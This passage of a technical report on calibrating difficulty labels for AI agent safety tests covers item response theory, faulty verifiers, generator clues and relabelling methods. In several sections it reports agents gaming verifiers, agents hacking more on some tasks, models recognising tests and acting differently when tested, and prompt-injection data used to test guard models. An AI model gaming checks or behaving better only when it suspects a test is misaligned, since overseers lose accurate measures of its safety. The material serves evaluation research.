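| Rule forbidding the action | one rule | no | less often followed by ten of 11 models |
| Specific or general warning | one instruction | no | less hacking by four of five agents |
| Solve time | the whole task | no, the shortcut stays the same | more hacking on slower tasks |
| Game level | settings, layout and hazards | yes | more harm by agents that ignore cost |

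Changing a single name, rule or instruction had the most consistent effects, partly because the researchers compared matched versions of the same scenarios or tasks.

### Comparing the levels with IRT difficulties

None of these studies compares the designers' levels with difficulties estimated by an IRT model. The rerun of the skill-file benchmark would suit this comparison well because it tested 13 models on the same 139 ambiguous cases, both with no rule and with a rule forbidding the action.

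Under the Rasch model, adding the rule to a case should change the log-odds of an unsafe action, ln(p / (1 − p)), by the same amount for every model. The rule made safe behaviour easier for all 11 models that still took some forbidden actions, but the drop in log-odds, estimated roughly from average rates, ranged from 1.0 to 2.2. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 23.0% to 8.6%, a drop of 1.2 in log-odds, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 82.7% to 40.3%, a drop of 2.0.

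An IRT model fitted to the individual cases could also estimate how much the rule's effect varies between cases, and therefore how often a case with the rule is still harder than another case without it. But with 13 models and one run each, the standard error of a single case's difficulty would be at least 0.55. The data could give a useful estimate of the rule's average effect, but only a rough ranking of the cases.

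## Tests that are hard because they are faulty

An IRT model gives a high difficulty to any test that most agents fail, even if they fail because the test is broken and not because they lack the skill or judgment it should measure. Such a test has false difficulty. A fault can also create false ease by letting agents pass without that skill or judgment.

### Four kinds of fault

Each of these faults could occur in the folder test:

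| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | the archive is read-only, so no agent can move documents into it | false difficulty |
| Missing requirement | the verifier expects the archive to be sorted by year, but the instruction doesn't mention it | false difficulty |
| Verifier rejects valid solutions | the verifier treats a protected file as altered if its "last opened" date has changed | false difficulty |
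| Verifier accepts doing nothing | the generator put no finished documents or duplicates in the folder | false ease |

The third fault would hurt careful agents most, because they open more files to see what they contain.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and attributed 23 (15%) to similar faults in the tests. In 16 cases, the verifier had rejected a valid solution, such as a correct list of five book recommendations. In the other seven, the task was broken. One task about a computer's battery percentage was impossible because the virtual machine had no battery data. The rate of wrongly recorded failures varied from none of 24 on one benchmark to 22% on two others. The researchers reviewed only failures, so they could not estimate how many passes were wrong.

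Safety tests may be especially prone to faults. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used a Claude model to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and in 42.2% of the safety and alignment tasks, the highest share of any field. About half of the problems flagged in safety tasks involved scoring, such as unreliable judge models.

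These shares are probably too high. When the researchers compared the auditor's findings with lists of known faults in three benchmarks, only 41% to 58% clearly matched. Some of the others were real faults missing from the lists. But even if only half of the flagged safety tasks have a major fault, that is still about a fifth of all safety tasks.

### Passing by doing nothing

In tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, some airline customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the airline's database unchanged, but so does doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent running on GPT-4o passed 35%.

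Later models often did worse than the empty agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for 14 model configurations on 50 of the airline tasks. At least seven scored below the empty agent's 38%, including GPT-5 at 30% and o3 at 20%. These models can clearly do more than an agent that does nothing, but any unwanted change to the database could make them fail a task that the empty agent passed.

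The benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, has the same problem. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) checked 146 of τ²-bench's airline and banking tasks and found 23 in which an agent that does nothing gets full marks. The verifier could distinguish a justified refusal from inactivity by also checking whether the agent looked up the booking and explained the rule to the customer.

### Artifact drift

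A test has an instruction, an environment, a reference solution and a verifier, and all four must agree on what counts as success. *Anchor* calls it artifact drift when designers make these parts separately and the parts end up describing slightly different tasks.

A mismatch between a test's setup program and its verifier can make the test falsely easy or falsely hard. Suppose the designer of the folder test increases the number of protected files from five to eight in the setup program but forgets to update the verifier. An agent can then delete the three added files and still pass. If the designer instead updates only the verifier, it looks for three files that never existed and fails every agent.

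In a generated suite, every test made from a faulty template can inherit the fault. If the template's tests all have the same difficulty label, the fault also changes the average failure rate for that label. But fixing the template repairs all of its tests. ERP-Bench reduces drift by deriving all four parts from one solved specification.

### Tasks that no agent passed

A task that every agent fails looks extremely hard, but the failure rate doesn't show why they failed. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines the production records of Terminal-Bench 3, a newer set of command-line tasks. The records cover 28,801 runs and 639 scored tasks, 125 of which no agent had honestly passed.

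The records include three kinds of control run:

- A reference run carries out the task author's own solution, which should pass.
- An empty run submits nothing, which should fail.
- A cheating run tells an agent to pass by any available route, which can expose a verifier that accepts false solutions.

The researchers combined these with logs and reviewers' comments and put each of the 125 tasks in the first category that fit:

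| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The author's solution fails | 14 |
| Infrastructure problems caused at least half of the agents' failures | 8 |
| Agents can pass only by getting around the verifier | 4 |
| The author's solution passed in every recorded reference run | 78 |
| The evidence is insufficient | 21 |

Only 78 tasks passed the checks. The other 47 had to be repaired, excluded or labelled unresolved. In one of those 47, all 18 ordinary runs ended in infrastructure failures before the agent did any substantial work. One task that passed had 33 failed runs, but its reference solution worked and infrastructure problems did not cause most of the failures.

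Even some of the 78 may be faulty. The records contain only one reference run for 53 of them. A successful reference run shows only that the verifier accepts one solution, so it might have rejected a different correct solution from an agent. But some of the 21 unresolved tasks may be sound but hard.

Low pass rates were common among faulty tasks that reviewers had rejected earlier. Agents passed an average of 17% of runs on submissions rejected as ambiguous and 18% on those rejected as broken or unstable. Sound but difficult tasks can have similar rates. Submissions whose verifiers were easy to fool had an average pass rate of 41%, so a moderate pass rate doesn't rule out faults either. A language model classified the reasons for rejection using the review discussions, so the categories are approximate.

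### When stronger models do worse

Comparing results across many models can reveal some faults in a test that its failure rate does not. One sign of a fault is negative discrimination, meaning that stronger models are less likely to pass the test than weaker ones.

A wrong answer key can make strong models score lower than weak ones. Suppose a question has four options and the key marks a wrong one. Weak models that guess will match the key about 25% of the time, while strong models will answer correctly and so almost never match it. Ambiguity can produce the same pattern if strong models answer according to a reasonable interpretation that the question's writer missed.

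Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this idea to search for errors in 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, based on the answers of 114 models. Some items ask for the correct answer to a question, and others ask which of several responses is best. They used a model with four parameters per item:

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)).

Here P is the chance of matching the key, c is that chance for very weak models, and d is that chance for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted a curve to each item twice, once with d set to 1, so that P rises with ability, and once with d set to 0, so that P falls. They flagged an item if the falling curve fitted better.

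This flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4 reviewed other models' arguments for and against each key, and judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or to have no clear best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% of those with a clear best answer were mislabelled. GPT-5.4 is a strong model itself, so it may share the other strong models' mistakes.

Land and Bikel also inspected the most strongly flagged items by hand and found three recurring causes:

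- **Mechanical labelling rules.** One item asks for a program in the Shakespeare Programming Language, but the response marked as better is written in a different language.
- **Errors copied from older benchmarks.** One question asks how many apples two people eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The key is 150. The correct answer, 240, isn't among the options.
- **No single best answer.** In one mathematics question, two of the options differ only by a space.

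Another 27 items could not be flagged this way because every generative model disagreed with the key, so strong and weak models scored the same on them. The researchers read these items and found that all were faulty: 22 were mislabelled and five had no clear best answer.

Negative discrimination is a reason to review an item but doesn't prove that it is faulty. The method flagged six of 165 items from GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions that Land and Bikel assumed to be correct. On those six, weak models seemed to guess while strong models gave the same plausible wrong answer.

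The method also needs many models. When it used all 114, 98% of the 100 most suspicious items were mislabelled. That share fell to 85% with 15 models and 71% with seven, so a developer with a dozen agents can expect more false alarms.

For safety tests, a "stronger" agent should mean one that is safer on similar tests, not a more capable one, because more capable agents can do more harm even on sound tests.

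### More faults among the "hard" tests

Suppose agents fail 20% of sound tests whether the label is "easy" or "hard", and nobody can pass a faulty test. If 10% of the easy tests and 30% of the hard ones are faulty, agents will fail 28% of the easy tests and 44% of the hard ones. The label then seems to predict failure, but only because more of the hard tests are faulty.

Something like this happened in the chat section of RM-Bench, one of the benchmarks in Land and Bikel's audit. Each item asks a model to choose the better of two responses. The hard version pairs a very short "better" response with a long, detailed "worse" one, to test whether the model prefers style to substance. Some of the short responses are too short to be useful. In an item about cooking snails, the supposedly better response is one sentence, while the other is a full recipe. The audit flagged 32% of the hard chat items,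 compared with 15% of the easy ones. In the code, mathematics and safety sections, the rates for hard and easy items differed little.

Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, had language models write 16,669 exam-style questions at five requested difficulty levels. Automatic checks and a judge model then removed questions that were ambiguous, had wrong answers or were otherwise unusable. These shares follow from the number of questions before and after filtering:

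| Requested level | Questions written | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 2,272 | 4% |
| 2 | 4,072 | 6% |
| 3 | 5,350 | 11% |
| 4 | 3,421 | 16% |
| 5 (hardest) | 1,554 | 20% |

The share of questions removed rises with each difficulty level and is almost five times as high at the hardest level as at the easiest. If the filter is roughly right, a developer who skipped it would have far more faulty questions at the hardest level. But the judge may have mistaken some difficult questions for faulty ones. Two people who reviewed a sample of 146 questions found fatal flaws in only five.

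Zheng and colleagues also compared the six models that wrote questions for every subject. The filter removed between 3.5% and 14.1% of each model's questions, and between 7.0% and 12.3% of each model's questions had negative discrimination. Models that had more questions removed tended to write questions that separated strong and weak models less well (correlation −0.62). The researchers conclude that many questions that look hard are actually faulty.

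That correlation is weak evidence because it is based on only six writers, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.95 to 0.39. Without GPT-5 mini, which did best on both measures, the correlation shrinks to about −0.15. The human review is also inconclusive. The rate of fatal flaws correlated at 0.46 with the share removed and 0.40 with the share of negative discrimination, but both intervals run from about −0.6 to 1. The rise in removals across the five levels is stronger evidence because it is based on thousands of questions.

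### Four checks before release

*Anchor* describes four checks that a developer can run on a generated suite:

| Check | Expected result | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Run an agent that does nothing | no credit | a verifier that accepts the starting state |
| Replay the reference solution | full credit | an impossible task, or a verifier that disagrees with the reference |
| Have a language model read all the parts together | no contradictions | missing requirements and other drift |
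| Flag impossible scores | no valid solution beats the known best one | a missing rule or a gap in the verifier |

On ERP-Bench, the do-nothing agent scored zero on all 300 tasks, and the reference solution got full credit on all of them. None of the 16,159 agent runs met every constraint and beat the best solution found by the solver. Such a result would have suggested a fault in the test. The folder test has no best cost to compare against, but it would be a similar warning sign if the verifier credited an agent with deleting 40 duplicates when the generator had created 30.

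Replaying the reference solution is especially important when a language model writes the verifier. Zhang and colleagues had GLM-5.2 write verifiers for 33 command-line tasks using eight harnesses. Depending on the harness, the verifiers accepted only 30% to 45% of the reference solutions, partly because some verifiers never returned a verdict. Without the replay, many of those tasks would have looked much harder than they were.

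The checks can all pass even when the shared specification is wrong. If the designer didn't know that the legal department also needs its drafts, the instruction, folder, reference solution and verifier will all leave the drafts unprotected. The checks can also miss a verifier that rejects other valid solutions, since the replay tries only one.

A verifier can reject the do-nothing agent and still be too lenient. Zhang and colleagues made slightly wrong versions of the reference solutions for τ²-bench, for example by skipping a required step. On 33 tasks, the verifier rejected the do-nothing agent but accepted at least one of these wrong versions. Across those tasks, it rejected an average of only 53% of the wrong versions per task.

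This gap matters even more for safety tests. In the folder test, the do-nothing agent and the reference solution both leave every protected file intact, so neither run shows whether the verifier would detect a deletion. The do-nothing agent should pass the safety check and fail only the task check. A developer therefore needs at least one more run, in which a script tidies the folder correctly but deletes one protected file. If the verifier accepts that run, the test will look easy no matter how many protected files the agents delete.

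## Clues left by the generator

A test with no other faults can still be too easy if its generator leaves a clue to the answer. Suppose the program that builds the folder tests writes the ordinary files first and the protected ones last, so the protected files always have the latest creation times. An agent that never deletes the newest files will then keep every protected file without reading a warning, even in the tests labelled "hard".

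The creation times are a generator artifact, a pattern that comes from how the program built the test rather than from the hazard. The agent's rule is a shortcut because it gets the right result without the judgment that the test is meant to measure. Other clues could be a phrase that opens every warning, a tool that appears only in dangerous tests, or the length of the prompt. An agent can learn these patterns if its developers train it on tests from the same generator, or if the tests leak into its training data.

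### A clue that never varies

The video game CoinRun is a well-known example that predates language-model agents. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) presents a program that generates its levels. A character starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right. Each level has a difficulty setting from 1 to 3, which affects the number and size of its sections and how often obstacles appear, but not the coin's position. When trained on an unlimited supply of levels, the better of two types of agent collected the coin in about 98% of new levels.

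In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with a coin always at the end of the level, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Their success when the coin was at the end was therefore not good evidence that they had learned to collect coins.

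An agent can also hit a moved coin by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The coin was in the same place in every level at all three difficulty settings, so neither the number of levels nor the difficulty setting could expose the shortcut. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere. More variation was needed in a maze game where the target was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. Agents kept relying on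 that location until Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position over quite a large region.

### What a clue does to a difficulty label

The effect on a label depends on which tests contain the clue. Suppose an agent that knows about the creation times deletes a protected file in 2% of runs when the clue is present. When the clue is absent, it fails as often as any other agent. If a share s of the tests at some level contain the clue, and other agents fail f of the time at that level, this agent's failure rate is

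s × 2% + (1 − s) × f.

The table gives three invented suites, with the figures for easy, medium and hard tests in that order:

| Suite | Tests with the clue | Failures of agents that don't know the clue | Failures of the agent that does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100%, 100%, 100% | 10%, 20%, 40% | 2%, 2%, 2% |
| B | 0%, 60%, 95% | 10%, 20%, 40% | 10%, 9%, 4% |
| C | 90%, 50%, 10% | 20%, 20%, 20% | 4%, 11%, 18% |

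In suite A, the clue makes all the difficulty levels about equally hard for the agent, so a good result on the hard tests doesn't show how it handles a hidden warning. In suite B, the clue makes tests labeled hard easier for the agent than tests labeled easy. This could happen if the script that adds a side note also creates the protected files, so that the clue appears mainly in tests with side notes. The labels are still right for other agents, and person-fit statistics would probably flag this one for passing hard tests and failing easy ones.

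Suite C is the most misleading. Without the clue, its tests are equally hard at every level, but the labels appear to work because the agent's failure rate rises at each level, giving a rank correlation of 1 between label and failure rate. If the developer switched to a generator that doesn't leave this clue, the agent would fail 20% of the time at every level and the correlation would disappear.

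### From a clue in the data to a changed decision

A clue in the data matters only if a model uses it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, separate three levels of evidence:

1. A simple cue predicts the label in the data, which here is "safe" or "unsafe" and not a difficulty level.
2. A model's decisions go along with the cue.
3. Changing only the cue changes the model's decision.

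These results come from tests of guards, not of the agents themselves. A guard is a model that looks at an agent's next action and allows or blocks it before it runs. The results show that agent-safety data contain usable clues and that a clue can change a model's decision, but not that clues make any agent behave more safely.

The first dataset, AgentDojo-Traj, has 1,220 steps from agents' runs in four domains, including banking. In some runs, a tool returns text that contains an attacker's instructions. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tried using only the tool's name to predict whether a step was unsafe. They looked up whether steps with that tool name were mostly safe or unsafe in the rest of the data. They scored this method with F1, which is 1 for a perfect method and combines the share of unsafe steps that were flagged with the share of flags that were correct.

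The lookup had an F1 of .901 when all four domains appeared in both parts of the data. When it was tested on an unseen domain, its F1 fell to .495, only slightly better than the score of about .45 from labeling every step unsafe. One reason is that only 17.3% of steps in the unseen domains used a tool name that appeared in the other three domains. But the lookup did no better on those steps. It labeled nearly all of them unsafe, including 64 of the 68 safe ones.

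The second dataset, AgentHarm-Traj, has a different kind of clue, the length of the interaction. Harmful interactions average 7.3 steps and harmless ones 1.65. The longer harmful interactions also make most steps unsafe, so a guard that blocked every step would have an F1 of .836. TS-Guard, a model built for this task, scored .902 when every step counted equally but only .719 when every interaction did. Its risk scores did depend on more than the tool call, since steps with the same tool and the same inputs averaged .922 in unsafe contexts and .413 in safe ones.

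For the second level of evidence, the researchers went back to AgentDojo-Traj, where a particular tag surrounds the attackers' text. All 352 unsafe steps have this tag somewhere in their history, but so do 321 of the 868 safe ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74.5% of the safe steps with the tag and 0.4% of those without it. That gap doesn't prove the tag caused the blocking, because the two groups also differ in their requests, histories and actions.

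The third level required paired edits. The researchers took 64 steps with the tag, half safe and half unsafe, and made several versions of each. One reworded the tag, one replaced the tool's name with a meaningless code, and one changed only the spacing of the data. The last edit shouldn't matter to any guard, so it serves as a placebo. The table shows how much more or less often the guards blocked a step after each edit:

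| Edit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | TS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag reworded | −8.33 points | 0.00 points | 3 of 64 decisions changed |
| Tool renamed | +11.46 points | +1.04 points | 3 of 63 decisions changed |
| Spacing only | −1.56 points | +1.04 points | not tested |

Haiku still blocked every unsafe step, so only its false alarm rate changed. The published accuracies imply that it blocked 53% of the safe steps in their original form, 36% with the reworded tag and 76% with the renamed tool. A developer who used the reworded tag would therefore have reported a noticeably better guard.

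Rewording the tag lowered the blocking rate for only six of the 64 steps, and renaming the tool raised it for nine and lowered it for two. These effects may be partly legitimate, since the new tag made the text's origin clearer by describing it as untrusted external content, and a meaningless tool name is some reason for caution. The same edits hardly affected Luna and TS-Guard, so the sensitivity depends on the guard as well as the dataset.

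Models may not use a clue even when it is very strong. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) examined a benchmark in which models judge whether a request is safe given a photograph, such as a question about camera settings from someone standing on a railway track. The unsafe photographs came from the web and the safe ones from an existing collection, and the unsafe ones tended to be larger. The rule "unsafe if the longest side is over 640 pixels" was right in 82.3% of cases, matching or beating six of seven commercial models. But when Barrios and Barrios gave all the images the same dimensions, the two best open models they tested ranked safe and unsafe scenes almost as well as before, so those two had evidently not been relying on size.

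### Clues that a model can learn from the test set

A designer can find out how much a model could gain from clues by training it to use them. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with questions about images and videos in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They trained a small language model on the text of four-fifths of a benchmark's questions, with the answers, and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every question had been tested once. They gave the model no images, so anything it gained came from the text.

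This training raised the model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 points on CV-Bench, two benchmarks made from templates. It made almost no difference on MMMU, whose exam questions were not made from templates. GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, but apparently from general knowledge rather than from patterns in the test.

The template-based questions have simple patterns. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer 2. When a CV-Bench question asks which of two objects is closer and one of them is "books", the answer is "books" in 60 of 64 cases. Dishwashers are all about 90 centimetres high, so a model can give the size of one without seeing it.

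A model can learn these patterns without access to the test itself. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points when tested with the video and by 18.8 points without it. A developer who saw only the first figure would probably conclude that the model had become much better at spatial reasoning.

VSI-Bench also labels its questions about relative direction easy, medium or hard. When the researchers filtered out questions that a model could guess from answer statistics, they removed 2.3% of the easy direction questions, 85.7% of the medium ones and 68.9% of the hard ones. They set the number of removals for each group by hand, so these percentages don't measure exactly how strong the clues were, but the percentages suggest that clues can be much more common at one difficulty level than another, as in suites B and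 C.

Clues also occur in tests that people wrote. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions, and its newer version asks a model to choose between a true and a false answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, including length, hedging and the number of negative words. Without seeing the questions, it identified the true answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 62.5% without the count of negative words.

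Negative words are partly a fair clue here, since the truth about a misconception is often that something doesn't happen. To test whether these words could also mislead, the researchers created 131 new pairs in which the false answers had the style of TruthfulQA's true ones. The six-feature classifier got all 131 wrong.

The researchers then trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models. Trained on the full benchmark, the classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B chose correctly in 27% of the new pairs. Trained on a cleaned set of 476 pairs, with the strongest clues removed, it reached 45%. Cleaning the training data clearly improved five of the nine classifiers on the new pairs, but none on another 131 pairs written in a natural style. Several classifiers had therefore learned a rule from the clues that failed when the style changed.

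Selecting questions with IRT doesn't remove such clues. A question can separate strong models from weak ones even when such clues reveal its answer. Other researchers had used IRT to choose a small set of TruthfulQA questions to stand in for the whole benchmark. In the 95 pairs that Namjoo and colleagues could use from that set, the six features revealed the answers about as well as in a random sample.

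### Recognizing a test as a test

The most general clue is that a test looks artificial. An agent that notices this may behave more carefully than it would in real use.

Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of both and asked which was which. The AUC of the models' ratings ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. In every commercial model family, the newest model did best. Some of this skill depends on clues that don't come from the test generator, such as which model wrote the replies. In a separate comparison of real conversations, that model's identity accounted for 11% of the variance in the ratings.

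These figures show what models can do when asked, which may differ from what they notice while working. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on both measures. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test on its own fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

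Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign to its answer whenever it classified the prompt as a test. Without any special instructions, the model added the sign to 90.8% of its answers on MMLU, the exam-style benchmark, and to 7.7% of its answers in real conversations. It added the sign for only 1.1% of the harmful agent tasks in AgentHarm and none of the harmful requests in HarmBench. This model mostly recognized exam questions, and its training probably strengthened that tendency, so other models may be better at recognizing safety tests.

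It is less clear whether recognising a test changes behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* didn't measure this. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, models with visible reasoning suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and in 6% of episodes in which the model kept acting on new camera images. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the model may have been more suspicious when the danger was obvious. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, then poured the liquid anyway.

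Experiments that directly alter a model's awareness of being tested provide better evidence, but their results are mixed. According to Donnelly and colleagues' review, some researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by strengthening or weakening signs of awareness, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Others added statements about being tested to the models' reasoning, or removed them, and found small effects at most. Recognising a test can therefore change some models' behaviour, but these studies don't show how much it affects the results of a typical safety test.

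If agents recognized tests more often at some difficulty levels than at others, this would distort the labels. A generator that makes tests harder by adding deadlines, side notes and conflicting orders may also make them less believable. If agents then became more careful, the hard tests would look easier than they are. A developer can check for this by asking several models to rate how believable a sample of tests from each level is, then comparing the ratings across levels.

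### Three ways to check for clues

The easiest check is a classifier given only the possible clue, because it requires no agent runs. For the folder tests, it would get each file's creation time, size and position in the list, but not its contents or any warning, and would predict whether the file is protected. The developer should compare its accuracy with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Repeating the check separately for easy, medium and hard tests is also worthwhile, because a clue distorts the labels most when it is more common at one level.

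A classifier can find only the clues that its inputs contain, and different classifiers find different clues. Brown and colleagues used the language model and a simpler program based on hand-picked features. Each selected the 200 VSI-Bench questions that looked most guessable, and the two selections had only about 19 questions in common. A poor score for one classifier is therefore weak evidence that a suite is free of clues.

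Another check is to hold out whole templates or sources. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained detectors of malicious prompts on 18 datasets. Their AUC was .996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets and .912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a detector could do well just by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. A generated suite has the same weakness if the right action is always the same within a template.

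Holding out templates doesn't rule out a clue left by the generator if the same generator made them all. CoinRun's agents did very well on unseen levels because those levels also had the coin at the end. A stronger check uses a second, independently written generator with the same difficulty settings. If agents' failures rise with the label in both suites, a clue from the first generator can't be the whole explanation. If they rise only in the first, a clue is one possible reason, but the settings may also work differently in the second generator.

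Paired edits test the agents themselves most directly. For the folder tests, the developer could shuffle the files' creation times and change nothing else. A neutral edit, such as changing the company's name, shows how much results vary after a change that shouldn't matter. The developer should run each version several times and alternate between versions, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger did, in case a hosted model changes during the experiment.

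Suppose an agent deletes a protected file in 5% of runs on the original hard tests, in 7% after the neutral edit and in 25% after the times are shuffled. The estimated effect of the clue is (25 − 5) − (7 − 5) = 18 percentage points. If shuffling the times doesn't change the failure rate on the easy tests, the clue made the hard tests look easier than they are, and the developer should compare the label with the failure rates from the shuffled versions.

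## Correcting and updating difficulty labels

A developer whose difficulty labels don't match agents' results can relabel the tests by measuring the finished tests, predicting difficulty from their features, or running a pilot. Measuring requires no agent runs, predicting requires results on other tests, and a pilot requires results on some of the tests themselves. Each method requires more resources than the one before it but gives better evidence that the new labels help predict failure.

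### Labelling tests by what they contain

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) labelled altered maths problems by their measured severity instead of the level requested. A language model rewrote 100 grade-school problems in seven ways, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant sentences, at five levels of severity. Of the 5,673 rewrites, 4,473 passed automatic checks, such as whether the numbers were unchanged. If a rewrite requested at level 3 measured as level 2, Golsefid recorded it as level 2.

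For five of the seven kinds of change, severity is the share of the text that changed:

severity = 1 − 2M / T,

where M is the number of matching characters in the original and altered versions and T is their combined length. Adding 100 characters to a 200-character problem makes M 200 and T 500, for a severity of 0.2. A sixth kind adds conflicting instructions, and its level depends on how forceful they are. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the model should say so. Its five levels are just five reasons why no answer exists.

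Accuracy for o4-mini, the best of four models, fell from 98% on the original problems to 65% at level 5, and accuracy for the weakest fell from 72% to 41%. Most of the drop came at level 5, and Golsefid attributes this to unanswerable problems with an impossible premise. Three of the models flagged only 7% to 8% of these problems. But level 5 for these problems is a category, not a measured severity. On the five kinds of change with a measured share of text, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept more than 80% of their normal accuracy at every level.

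Measured severity therefore hardly predicted failure for the stronger models. The new labels are correct, but only as descriptions of the tests' structural difficulty. Counting the files in each finished folder is still worthwhile, because predictions based on a test's features require the correct features. The count would catch, for example, a "hard" test generated with only 60 files.

### Predicting difficulty from features

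*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) fitted the Rasch model to agents' public results on four coding benchmarks, then trained a regression to predict each task's difficulty from its features. Some features were embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. Others were a language model's ratings of the task on 15 questions, such as how much specialist knowledge it needs. The method predicts whether an agent will succeed on a new task by combining the task's predicted difficulty with the agent's ability.

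These are the AUC scores for predicting success, where 0.5 is chance:

| What the method had to predict | From agents' past success rates | With task features added | With difficulties fitted to all the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| New tasks, SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| New tasks, GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| New tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
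| Unseen benchmark, SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| Unseen benchmark, GSO | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

The features help everywhere, but they close at most about half of the gap between the first and last columns. On SWE-bench Verified, also showing the grading model the code, the tests and the reference solution raised the score from 0.786 with the task statement alone to 0.845. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 the difference was only 0.01.

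AUC mixes differences between agents with differences between tasks, so it doesn't show how well the method ranks tasks. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* measures task ranking directly, using 5,230 tasks and 497 combinations of model and harness. Its strongest single kind of feature is entropy, which measures how uncertain a smaller model is about each next word as it reads Claude Sonnet 4.6's written reasoning about a task.

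Predictions using all the features combined had a rank correlation with measured difficulty of 0.399 for new tasks from known benchmarks and 0.225 for tasks from unseen benchmarks. In a slightly different run of the experiment, the predictions put 68% of pairs of tasks in the right order on known benchmarks and 60% on unseen ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

Difficulty is harder to predict on unseen benchmarks because the same feature can indicate a hard task on one benchmark and an easy task on another. Kordi and colleagues found that long answers were associated with harder problems in one maths set but with easier questions in an exam set. A predictor trained on a benchmark's results can learn such patterns, including how strict the benchmark's verifier is, and they may not hold elsewhere. Results from two prediction methods support this explanation. Random forests, which can learn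 complicated rules, scored 0.475 on known benchmarks and 0.130 on unseen ones, while linear regression scored 0.451 and 0.295.

For the folder suite, I expect a predictor to be somewhat useful for new tests from a template that agents have already run. A new template is closer to an unseen benchmark. For safety labels, the predictor would need to be trained on results from the safety check.

Predicting difficulty from task features is attractive because it uses fewer tokens than running the agent. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* estimates that ten runs on each of 100 tasks would use about 100 million input tokens, while computing the features would use about 4 million.

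The same work suggests using the gap between predicted and measured difficulty to find faulty tests. One SWE-bench Verified task with missing information was 1.41 standard deviations harder than predicted, and another that models may have seen in training was 0.56 easier. Both tasks had a predicted difficulty of 0.05, so measured difficulty alone would have been enough to distinguish them. These examples therefore don't show that the prediction helps find faulty tests.

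### Combining a prediction with a pilot

In human testing, calibrating an item often takes hundreds of responses, according to *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM* (2026), but item features can reduce that number by giving a starting estimate that the responses then correct.

Suppose the features of a folder test predict a difficulty of 1.2, with a typical error of 0.8, and a pilot with twelve agents gives an estimate of 0.4, with a standard error of 0.58. Weighting each value by one over its squared error gives a combined estimate of 0.68, with a standard error of 0.47. Without the prediction, the pilot would need about 18 agents to get an error that small.

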